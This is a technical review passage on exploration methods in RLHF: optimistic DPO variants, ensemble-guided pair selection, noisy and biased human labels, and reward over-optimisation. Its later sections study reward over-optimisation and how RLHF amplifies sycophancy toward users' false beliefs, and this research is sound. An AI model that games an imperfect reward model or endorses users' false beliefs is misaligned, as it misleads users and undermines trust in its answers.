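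Chatterji and colleagues ran REINFORCE, rather than their optimistic algorithm, on a grid task that looks hard to explore because an episode succeeds only if the learner spends its last three steps at or next to a goal. REINFORCE is a policy gradient method that makes the actions of successful episodes more likely and has no bonus for uncertainty. Its success rate rose, so one verdict per episode was enough to learn from.

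The task is easier than it looks because the start and goal both move at random in every episode and are sometimes close together. A rough calculation suggests that a learner moving at random succeeds in about 0.8% of episodes. With 30 episodes per update, about one update in five contains a success. The learner learns nothing new from the other batches because REINFORCE multiplies every term by the label, which is 0. With a fixed and distant goal, the first success might take a very long time.

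The cart-and-pole task of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues has many more steps but no obvious trap, since keeping the pole up a little longer earns more reward. Their sampling methods received at most 150 comparisons, yet roughly matched a standard algorithm that used 4.9 million true rewards.

This experiment does show that exploration can worsen the policies used during training. When Schlaginhaufen and colleagues centred the random draws on zero, so that the learner ignored its own estimate while exploring, the policies during training were poor, although the final policy was still competitive. They could also have tested greedy choice by centring the draws on the estimate and setting the noise to zero.

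*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with recorded data. Its method starts from a set of recorded comparisons, then draws two models from the posterior in each round and compares the resulting policies. The simulated judge can be unsure of its choices and mistaken about the true reward. In two benchmark tasks, the method outperformed DPO and IPO, which train a policy directly on recorded comparisons. However, DPO and IPO received no new labels, so the advantage could come from the extra data rather than from sampling. A comparison with a greedy learner that also collected new labels would have separated the two explanations.

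### Tuned and theoretical exploration

Most of these simulations use much less exploration than the theory requires. In Wu and colleagues' proof, the weight on uncertainty is 13.5 for 1,000 candidate reward models, 1,000 rounds and a 5% probability of failure. Their simulation uses weights of 0.3 and 0.5, which are 27 to 45 times smaller, and they give no derivation for these values.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the theoretical width of their random draws with a schedule that rises from 1.01 in the first round to 3.4 in the thirtieth. The theoretical width contains √κ, which would be about 5 × 10²¹ if the totals of two episodes could differ by 100 points.

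Du and colleagues don't mention any tuning, but they almost certainly didn't use all the settings in their theorems. Their optimistic algorithm for summed scores with known transitions begins with a planned phase in which the labels don't affect the learner's choices. For 3 states and 5 actions, the published formula makes this phase at least 1,500 episodes long. The whole simulation lasted 1,000 episodes, so either the code used a shorter phase or the learner never acted on a label.

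There is a similar doubt about the verdict simulation, whose code probably used less noise than the theorem requires. Each step earns 0.5 in a good state and −0.5 in a bad one, and one of the five actions leads to a good state with probability 0.9, the others with probability 0.1. Even with known transitions, a verdict after every step and the most favourable penalty λ, the formula for the sampling noise gives each reward a standard deviation of about 40 after 30,000 episodes. A learner with that much noise would act almost at random, yet Du and colleagues found that regret fell steeply as the number of verdicts rose.

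They attribute the steep fall to the flat top of the logistic curve. This is still plausible because the best policy in this task scores about 40 on average.

The simulations mostly test scaled-down versions of the algorithms, which the theorems don't cover. Tuning also gives an exploring learner an advantage over a greedy learner, which has no exploration setting to tune. The exploring learner would not have this advantage with real people. Novoseller and colleagues ran each setting 30 times and kept the setting that earned the most true reward. A laboratory with a few hundred human labels can't measure true reward and has too few labels for the repetitions.

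### An experiment that would separate the rules

A better test would use a task in which greedy choice can miss the reward, and would vary how closely the learner is tied to the reference policy. One such task is a chain of 11 states with episodes of 10 steps. The learner starts at one end and moves forward or back at each step, so it reaches the far end only if it moves forward every time. A person labels each episode once, giving a thumbs up with probability 0.9 if the learner reached the far end and 0.1 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each direction half the time, so it reaches the far end in one of every 1,024 episodes on average.

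The formula for the best penalised policy shows what there is to gain at each η, if the reward is the probability of a thumbs up and the penalty applies to the whole episode:

| η | How often the best policy reaches the far end | Regret of the reference policy over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 9.4 |
| 10 | 74% | 136 |

At η = 1, even a learner that ignored every label would have almost no regret, so the experiment could not distinguish good rules from bad ones. At η = 10, finding the far end matters a great deal. A greedy learner that estimates the same reward for untried episodes as for tried ones would follow the reference policy and take 1,024 episodes on average to reach the far end. An optimistic learner that had learned that the rest of the chain was worth 0.1, and assumed a reward of 1 at the far end, would go there in 89% of episodes.

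The reward model needs a separate feature for the far end. If the hidden score rose with distance, a greedy learner could learn from short walks to keep going. The learner should also draw only one episode per round, from its own policy, so that the reference policy doesn't add exploration. There are only 1,024 possible action sequences, so a computer can check them all and find the optimistic policy exactly.

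The experimenter could separate the effect of optimism from that of tuning by running each exploring rule twice, once with the theoretical constant and once with a constant tuned on a shorter chain of, say, 8 steps. A second chain with its only reward near the start would measure the reward lost to unnecessary exploration. The theory suggests that greedy choice will be slow on the first chain at η = 10, but it doesn't establish at what η a bonus begins to outperform greedy choice, or whether a bonus tuned on a short chain is still large enough on a longer one.

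Five runs would be too few to measure the greedy learner's average regret reliably. In 1,000 episodes at η = 10, the learner would reach the far end at least once in about 62% of runs, so the average would depend heavily on how many of the five runs happened to do so. An estimate of that percentage would have a standard error of 22 percentage points with five runs and 5 points with 100 runs, the number that Novoseller and colleagues used.

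## Language-model experiments with exploration bonuses

In these experiments, an episode is one response to a prompt, and each label compares two responses. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can compute the confidence set (the reward models that still fit the labels) at that size. In 2024, three groups independently found a way to be optimistic without it. Each group added one term to a standard training objective, so that among models that fit the labels about equally well, training favours those that predict a higher reward.

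### Optimism as an extra term in training

All three methods build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Papers in this field write the weight of the penalty as β, which equals 1/η and has nothing to do with the confidence radius of earlier sections. The best penalised policy for a reward R is proportional to π_ref(a) e^(R(a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

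R(a) = β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z

Every policy is therefore the best one for some reward. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so Z cancels, and DPO can adjust π directly until the implied differences predict the labels. If a⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and a⁻ the other, it minimises

L(π) = −Σ ln μ(β ln(π(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)) − β ln(π(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻)))

*Online DPO* repeats this in rounds, drawing two responses from the current policy each time. It is greedy because L has no term that rewards uncertainty.

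*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adds optimism by subtracting αJ*(R) from the loss. J*(R) is the highest penalised value that any policy could reach if R were the true reward, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Li and Yan (2025) point out in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this is a softer version of searching a confidence set. The learner weighs each reward model's fit against J*(R) instead of excluding models that fit worse than some limit.

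One obstacle is that adding a constant to every reward raises J* without changing any prediction. Cen and colleagues therefore require the rewards to average zero over responses from a fixed *calibration policy*. For the best policy, R(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) equals β ln Z for every response, so J* is the average of β ln Z over prompts. Averaging the same expression over the calibration policy removes R and leaves

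J*(R) = −β E[ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))]

where a comes from the calibration policy. Since π_ref is fixed, the learner only has to add αβ E[ln π(a)] to the DPO loss, which lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derive nearly the same term in other ways.

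| Method | Term added to the loss | Source of the responses in that term | Responses that the judge compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO (Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization) | αβ E[ln π(a)] | calibration policy | two from the current policy |
| XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization) | α Σ ln π(a) | reference policy, one per round | one from the current policy, one from the reference policy |
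| SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models) | αβ E[ln π(a)] | reference policy, replaced by the latest model after each iteration | a new response and two recorded ones |

### What the term does to one response

Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1. The calibration policy always gives A, β is 1, α is 5, and the rewards of A and B can differ by at most 1. The next table shows the probability of B after training on comparisons between A and B, with and without the VPO term. The figures come from minimising the formulas above, not from the papers.

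| Comparisons | Won by B | Probability of B, DPO | Probability of B, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 4 | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The term gives the untested response the highest reward possible under the model, and its effect fades as labels accumulate. It serves the same purpose as the explicit bonus in earlier sections, but without measuring uncertainty.

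With a smaller β, training can miss the optimistic solution. With β = 0.1 and the same ten comparisons, the objective has two local minima. B has a probability of 0.2% at the first and above 99.9% at the second, which is the optimistic solution. The second fits the labels worse but gives a lower total. Training that starts from the reference policy and always moves downhill stops at the first. Xie and colleagues expect their own objective to become harder to optimise as β shrinks.

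If the learner finds the optimum, XPO is guaranteed to need at most on the order of C_cov ln(P)/ε² rounds, where P is the number of candidate policies and C_cov is the coverability coefficient for whole responses. The bound also contains a factor exponential in the largest possible reward, but none exponential in 1/β.

Online DPO can't have such a guarantee. Xie and colleagues prove this using an example with two responses, where the better one is very rare under the reference policy. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. In the proof, ties between policies go to the reference policy, as in the earlier example of a rare good response.

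For rewards that are linear in known features, VPO's regret bound grows as √N but includes a factor of e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the weights. This factor is about 160,000 when C = 1 and β = 0.1.

### Comparing the wrong pairs

Li and Yan prove that the exponential inefficiency can occur and show that it results from how the pairs are chosen. Their first example has three responses, the best with a reward of 1 and the other two with 0. The reference policy produces each response equally often, and the calibration policy mostly or always produces the best one.

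VPO is optimistic about how much better the other two responses might be than the calibration response, so its policy favours both of them. Because it draws its pairs from that policy, nearly all of its labels compare one poor response with the other. These labels give no information about how either compares with the calibration response, which is the best of the three, and the optimism persists. With probability at least 16%, every policy after the first falls at least ½ short of the best for ½e^(R/β) rounds, where R is the largest reward the learner considers possible. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

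Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as the theoretical version of XPO does, would fix this case but fails in another. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a response that scores 0, while two rare responses score 10 and 8. Both beat the usual response more than 99.9% of the time, so the labels hardly distinguish them. The logistic curve is nearly flat at such large score gaps, which is also why a poor fixed benchmark was wasteful in the section on comparisons. If each of the two rare responses has a reference probability of 1 in 100,000, and β is at most 0.8, the learner has at least a 1 in 64 chance of staying 0.01 or more below the best for about 11,000 rounds.

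Li and Yan propose using the current policy as the calibration policy, so that the benchmark improves with the learner. Their scheme then compares a response from the previous policy with one from the new policy, much as Wu and Sun do. Its regret is of order N^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on the other parameters.

Here β is again the weight on the penalty, so the exponent equals (1 + η)/(1 + 2η):

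| β | η | Exponent of N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 |

As the penalty weakens, the guarantee improves, but the theorem for greedy sampling near a reference policy becomes useless. Weak penalties are common in practice. According to Li and Yan, the best penalty weight β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, was about 0.01 to 0.02.

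The proof covers a short list of options without prompts, and its bound grows with the square of the number of options. A language model has so many possible responses that such a bound is uninformative. Only the advice about which pairs to compare carries over to language models.

### A bonus that cancels itself

The second criticism concerns the bonus itself. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine the formulation in which the learner maximises J* without calibration. If the implied reward is simply β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)), then

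Z = Σ π_ref(a) e^(R(a)/β) = Σ π(a) = 1

and J* = β ln Z is 0 for every policy. The bonus is a constant, and training produces the same policies as it would without one.

With other penalties, the uncalibrated bonus does harm. For the forward Kullback–Leibler penalty, it becomes the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the reference policy's responses, which is highest when π equals π_ref. The bonus therefore rewards the learner for staying with responses the reference model already favours.

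This does not show that XPO, SELM and VPO fail as their developers ran them. The terms in XPO and SELM have the opposite sign, and VPO's calibration removes the constant. Li and colleagues count the practical versions of all three as special cases of their corrected bonus.

Li and colleagues consider a bonus optimistic if it raises a response's probability less, or lowers it more, the more often past policies gave that response. They use the reference policy in place of those past policies. Under the usual penalty, two bonuses that meet this condition are −E[π(a)], averaged over the reference policy, and E[1/π(a)]. In training, they apply the bonus only to rejected responses so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely.

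The condition treats each response's probability separately, although probabilities have to add up to 1, and this changes the result in the example with A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. Starting from the reference policy, a small step that increases −E[π(a)] moves probability from A to B. The term in XPO and SELM has no first-order effect at that point, and afterwards it pushes the policy further in whichever direction the labels have already moved it. A small step that increases E[1/π(a)] moves probability from B to A, which is the wrong direction. A real language model spreads its probability over many more responses, so we can't use this example to predict how the bonuses behave in practice, but it shows that the condition alone can't guarantee exploration.

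### Measured gains from the bonuses

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B that had not yet been trained on preferences. They used three sets of 20,000 prompts, with one pair of responses per prompt. Another 8-billion-parameter model judged each pair. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0.

Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the run sampled both responses from the current policy and reduced α from 0.00001 in the first iteration to 0.000005 in the second and 0 in the third.

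Zhang and colleagues trained two models with SELM on about 61,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters, ranked each new response against two recorded ones. The researchers first tuned iterative DPO, the baseline without an exploration bonus, and then used its best settings for SELM.

Both groups measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges answers to chat prompts. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

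| Method and starting model | Before training | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | 9.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 8.0% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 33.2% | 34.7% |

Training without a bonus accounts for 87% to 90% of each total improvement. The remaining 1.5 to 2.1 points are smaller than the noise between runs. Xie and colleagues caution that two runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points.

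The gains also appeared late. XPO was 1.1 points behind its baseline after one iteration, and SELM was slightly behind on both models after two. A delay is plausible if the bonus works by collecting better data for later rounds, but a chance difference in the last iteration would produce the same pattern.

Some other results favour the bonus. XPO scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, against 24.9 for its baseline. On school mathematics problems it scored 76.0%, while the baseline fell to 72.9%. In direct comparisons, the Zephyr model trained with SELM beat one trained with iterative DPO on twice as much data. Zhang and colleagues found that a very small α gave much the same results as no bonus, and that a large α made SELM less effective.

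Li and colleagues ran all the methods in the same set-up, with three iterations, UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as judge. The next table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, under the usual penalty.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
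| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

Each of the older bonuses helped on one model and hurt on the other, and their average effect over the six results was −0.1 points. The corrected bonus improved on DPO in all six of its results, by 1.7 points on average, but Li and colleagues give no error bars. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its three versions scored 24.9%, 26.1% and 28.3%, against 25.7% for DPO.

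The responses showed little sign of becoming more varied. Of the four-word sequences in the sampled responses, 84.2% were distinct with DPO and 84.2% to 84.5% with the corrected bonus. The models did give more responses that were improbable under the reference policy.

The VPO paper also reports improvements in summarising online posts. Its clearest evidence about regret comes from simulations with 10 or 50 possible responses, averaged over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner without the exploration bonus in the first 100 iterations, but lower regret in the long run.

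### A test on problems the model rarely solves

A bonus should matter most when the reference model seldom gives a good response. Li and colleagues tested this by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,000 mathematics problems, after removing about 5,000 that the model could solve within two attempts. A program checked whether each answer was correct, and each training pair contained one right and one wrong response.

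The next table gives the percentage of test problems that each trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | DPO | General Exploratory Bonus, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are much larger than those on chat prompts, as the theory suggests. The pattern across versions fits the theory less well, because the version based on 1/π scores highest on all three tests even though it pushes the wrong way in the two-response example. The bonus may therefore help partly for a reason other than the one in the proof.

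The experiment also provides little evidence about noisy labels, because a program that checks answers makes few mistakes. A human judge who sometimes prefers a wrong answer would give the learner a weaker signal about a rare correct answer.

### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

Other researchers estimate the uncertainty and use it to decide which responses to show the judge. They usually use an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. The models agree where the labels are enough to determine the answer and tend to differ elsewhere. Choosing one member at random approximates posterior sampling.

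*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes an early version that uses an ensemble of whole language models. For each prompt, it picks one model at random to write both responses. Keeping many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory, and two responses from the same model may be too similar for a comparison to be informative.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) instead use an *epistemic neural network*, a reward model with an extra random input. Each value of that input gives a different plausible reward for the same response. Their best method, *double Thompson sampling*, chooses both responses according to the probability that each is the best. It reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than the alternatives. However, they updated only the reward model, not the language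 model that wrote the responses.

A larger follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), trained both. The language model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, and the 200,000 training prompts covered topics from coding to reading comprehension. The judge was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it computed a preference probability from the Bradley–Terry model and drew the label at random with that probability, so the labels were noisy.

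The method chooses a pair for each prompt as follows:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the probability that the first response in each pair will win. The networks share the main reward model's internal representation, so they increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.
3. The learner picks the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most and sends it to the judge.
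4. After 64 prompts, it updates the reward model, the ensemble and the language model.

If every network predicts a probability of 0.5, the label will be very noisy, but the variance of the predictions is zero, so the learner skips the pair. If half of them predict 0.9 and half 0.1, the label will help show which half is right. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

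This rule is not optimistic, because it gives no credit for a high possible reward. It resembles the search for the most uncertain pair in Dueling RL, but it considers only responses that the current policy produces. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears among 16 samples about 1.6% of the time. The rule can find an informative pair among common kinds of answer, but it does not steer the model towards very rare ones, which is what a bonus is meant to do.

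With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a conventional learner that had 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels it would match a conventional learner that had a billion. This projection extends the conventional learner's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested, so it depends on a fitted formula holding far outside the data.

Preference-based policy optimisation, a 2025 method, trains the language model and a reward model as opponents in a min-max game. The reward model must stay within an explicit confidence set of models that fit the comparisons so far. This tends to produce unfavourable rewards, so the method is more cautious than optimistic. It explores by repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the changing policy. The method has proven regret bounds and did better than existing preference methods on five benchmarks.

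### Exploration or fresh data?

A learner that keeps labelling its own latest responses has an advantage over one with a fixed dataset, even if it never explores deliberately. Asghari and colleagues compared four learners that differ in how they collect data:

| Learner | Policy that writes the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | starting model throughout | random |
| Periodic | a newly trained model every 25,600 labels | random |
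| Online | current model, updated every 64 labels | random, from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | current model, updated every 64 labels | most uncertain, from 16 responses |

The tenfold saving compares the last learner with the first, so it includes the benefit of fresh data. Only a comparison of the last two learners isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. Even there, the information-directed learner has a slightly larger reward network, though Asghari and colleagues found that this larger network did not help the other learners. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring large gains, but they show the difference between the last two learners only as curves without error bars and do not report a separate label saving for it.

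Another part of the saving comes from keeping training stable. Earlier online methods improved and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. Without it, the online learner had to stop early or learn more slowly, and did worse either way. The conventional learner may also have been easier to beat than a well-tuned periodic one, which had not yet produced its first new model at 20,000 labels.

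XPO, SELM and the General Exploratory Bonus were each also run without the bonus, using the same number of iterations and fresh responses, so the difference between the two runs is the effect of the bonus. On chat prompts, that effect is about 2 points or less in most comparisons. It is clearly larger only on the difficult mathematics problems.

Even this comparison doesn't prove that exploration caused the gain. The bonus changes both how the model learns from its data and which responses it writes next, and either change could improve the final model. A cleaner experiment would collect one dataset with the bonus and another without it, then train a new model on each with plain DPO. XPO's third iteration comes close to this, because α was 0 in that iteration and XPO kept its lead. None of these studies reports the full experiment, which would need enough repeated runs to measure a difference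 of 2 points.

The measurements in this section come from four studies, by Xie, Zhang, Li and Asghari and their colleagues. All four used a model or a program as the judge during training, and none collected new labels from people. A model judges the millionth pair the same way as the first, and the Bradley–Terry judge used by Asghari and colleagues follows exactly the rule that their learner assumes.

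## Real human labels: disagreement, bias and the cost of exploring

The proofs assume that each label is an independent draw from a fixed logistic curve, but human labels depart from this assumption. Two people often disagree about the same pair of answers, one person can judge the same answer differently on different days, and many people share a liking for long or agreeable answers. A learner can average out some of these errors by collecting more labels, but not others.

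### Disagreement between people

In OpenAI's InstructGPT study, two hired raters picked the same answer about 73% of the time, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled their data only about 63% of the time, on about 320 comparisons.

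Disagreement alone doesn't contradict the logistic model. If every pair had the same score gap and both raters drew independently from the same curve, 73% agreement would mean that each rater picks the better answer with probability 0.84. But the agreement rate would also be 73% if 84% of people always preferred one answer and the other 16% always preferred the other. A hundred labels from one person are as good as one label each from a hundred people in the first case, whereas in the second a person's later labels add nothing to their first.

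This matters because a few people often produce most of the labels. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of their data when they first reviewed it. If tastes differ in a lasting way, an estimate from 20 people of the share of the population that prefers an answer has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even if each person labels thousands of pairs. The confidence sets in the proofs would still keep shrinking as those labels accumulated.

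*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can come from ambiguous text or differing values rather than mistakes. It cites PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. If 60% of users want detail and 40% want brevity, a learner with one reward model can explore until it has a precise estimate of the 60% figure, and will then give everyone the detailed answer.

### Inconsistency and drift

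Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

Wording also changed the ratings. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. Of 281 paired ratings, 17% differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

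Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unknown whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

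Evidence about drift over months is much thinner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists it among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, but gives no measurements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change what raters prefer. Their paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. If s stands for the rater's state, the learner sees the average over states of

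P(a preferred to b | s) = μ(R(a | s) − R(b | s))

Independent shifts in a rater's state that are centred on a stable preference act much like extra noise. They also make the gap between two answers look smaller, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. If the true gap is 1 and the rater's state adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the better answer wins 69% of the time instead of 73%, and the learner estimates a gap of 0.8. Averaging more labels does not remove a shift that persists in one direction.

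The learner may itself cause labellers' standards to drift. Bai and colleagues measured smaller differences between their models than in an earlier experiment, and suggest this may be partly because the crowdworkers had become used to better answers. Lancewicki and Mansour's method works with changing standards only if they don't depend on what the learner does.

### A liking for long and agreeable answers

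In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. This doesn't prove a bias, because longer responses may contain more useful material.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of length and quality. The researchers had a language model write legal documents at several levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to compare them. The better document was almost always longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and 12 of the attorneys judged 300 pairs again. Their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 41). The test is imperfect because the longer versions may have included more useful analysis.

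People also seem to reward agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. These scores come from reward models, not people, but Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

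Raters may also respond to features that have little to do with content. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing language models, warns that users may favour confident or conversational answers, emojis and fast replies, and that some may vote without reading both answers carefully. According to the paper, these effects are hard to eliminate during data collection.

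### Errors that more labels cannot remove

The attorneys' verdicts make a convenient example of a rater who adds a fixed credit for length. Suppose that the whole effect of length is bias. On the logistic curve, win rates of 70.3% and 43.7% correspond to score gaps of 0.86 and −0.25. These fit a quality advantage of 0.30 for the better document and a credit of 0.56 for whichever document is longer:

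0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 when the better document is longer

0.30 − 0.56 = −0.26 when it is shorter (the difference from −0.25 is rounding)

Suppose a learner chooses between a short, better document and a long, weaker one. The better document has a 23% chance of winning a majority of 10 labels, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a majority of 1,000. The estimated gap converges to −0.25, so more labels make the learner more confident that the weaker document is better.

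An optimistic learner would try both documents, settle on the long one and satisfy its regret bound, because the bound applies to regret against the reward that generates the labels. It would still lose 0.30 points of quality per round for as long as it ran. Exploration can't remove this error, because the error comes from the labels and not from scarce data.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for agreement, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can match the population's preferences exactly. On average, the learned reward then favours agreeing answers if and only if the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one are positive. Training a model to increase this reward amplifies the bias. When a penalty keeps the update small, the frequency of agreement changes, to first order, in proportion to the covariance between agreement and reward among the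 starting model's answers.

Varied comparisons can still help measure a bias. By comparing long and short versions of equally good documents, a learner could estimate the length credit at 0.56. It could not tell from the labels whether length deserves that credit, so someone has to decide that using other information. A designer who decides it doesn't could subtract 0.56 from the longer document's reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for agreement, but it requires a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief.

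### Does optimism worsen over-optimisation?

Training against an imperfect reward model tends to produce answers that the model scores highly but people do not, a problem called *reward over-optimisation*. Greedy learners have this problem too, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If the estimated rewards of 100 equally good answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 2.5 above the true reward.

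A bonus appears to make this worse. The bonus inflates highly uncertain rewards, as *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out, so the learner goes where the reward model has been tested least.

Suppose that the reward is the probability of a thumbs up, and the learner has to choose between a familiar answer and an unfamiliar one:

| Answer | Estimate | Margin of error | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value | True value |
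|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Both the greedy and the optimistic learner choose the unfamiliar answer, even though it is worse, and they will keep choosing it unless they receive more labels. If each answer they give receives a new verdict, the unfamiliar answer's estimated value falls towards 0.40. After about 100 verdicts the margin of error is about 0.10, so the optimistic value is near 0.50 and the optimistic learner returns to the familiar answer. The main reply to the charge against optimism is that the bonus leads the learner to answers the reward model has misjudged, and the new labels correct those errors.

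Experiments with repeated labelling support the second half of this reply. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model in four rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers to 1,000 prompts. They used a larger reward model in place of a human judge. After one round, training the model too far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive at the same distance. The improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

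None of these runs used an exploration bonus, so they don't show whether a bonus finds errors faster than it creates them. They do show that new labels alone are not enough. The reward model improved most when Wolf and colleagues trained it on the labels from every round instead of only the latest. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable. A policy continued from the previous round could not recover after over-optimising a second time.

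The reply also works only if the raters can recognise the mistake. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If an optimistic learner tried adding such links, the labels would confirm its guess. In the table, a rater with the same blind spot as the reward model would give the unfamiliar answer a thumbs up 65% of the time, so the learner would keep it.

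The errors must also be few enough to correct one by one, and the neural-network example of Dong and colleagues had far too many. Li and Yan try to avoid wasting labels by focusing comparisons on the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

The exploration bonus belongs in the policy that collects data, because users gain nothing from an answer chosen mainly for being untested. A developer can remove the bonus before release and train the final policy on all the labels.

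A policy can also miss good answers if it reduces the probability of rarely tried ones too early, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Zhang uses past data to build a bonus for uncertain answers and reports that this method outperforms strong baselines.

### Pessimism when no new labels are available

When the learner can't collect more labels, it can be pessimistic instead, as the OPAC algorithm is with recorded data. With the table's numbers, a pessimistic learner subtracts the margin of error, gets 0.55 for the familiar answer and 0.35 for the unfamiliar one, and correctly chooses the familiar one. If the unfamiliar answer's true value had been 0.90, the learner would have missed the better answer.

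Wolf and colleagues tested one practical version, in which the policy maximises the lowest score given by the reward models from successive rounds. This version benefited considerably from larger reward models, and by the fourth round it came close to the method that pooled all the labels.

Pessimism doesn't remove label bias either, because it only protects against uncertainty. If every reward model in a group learned from raters who give a credit of 0.56 for length, every model's score will include roughly that credit, even the lowest.

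### What developers have disclosed

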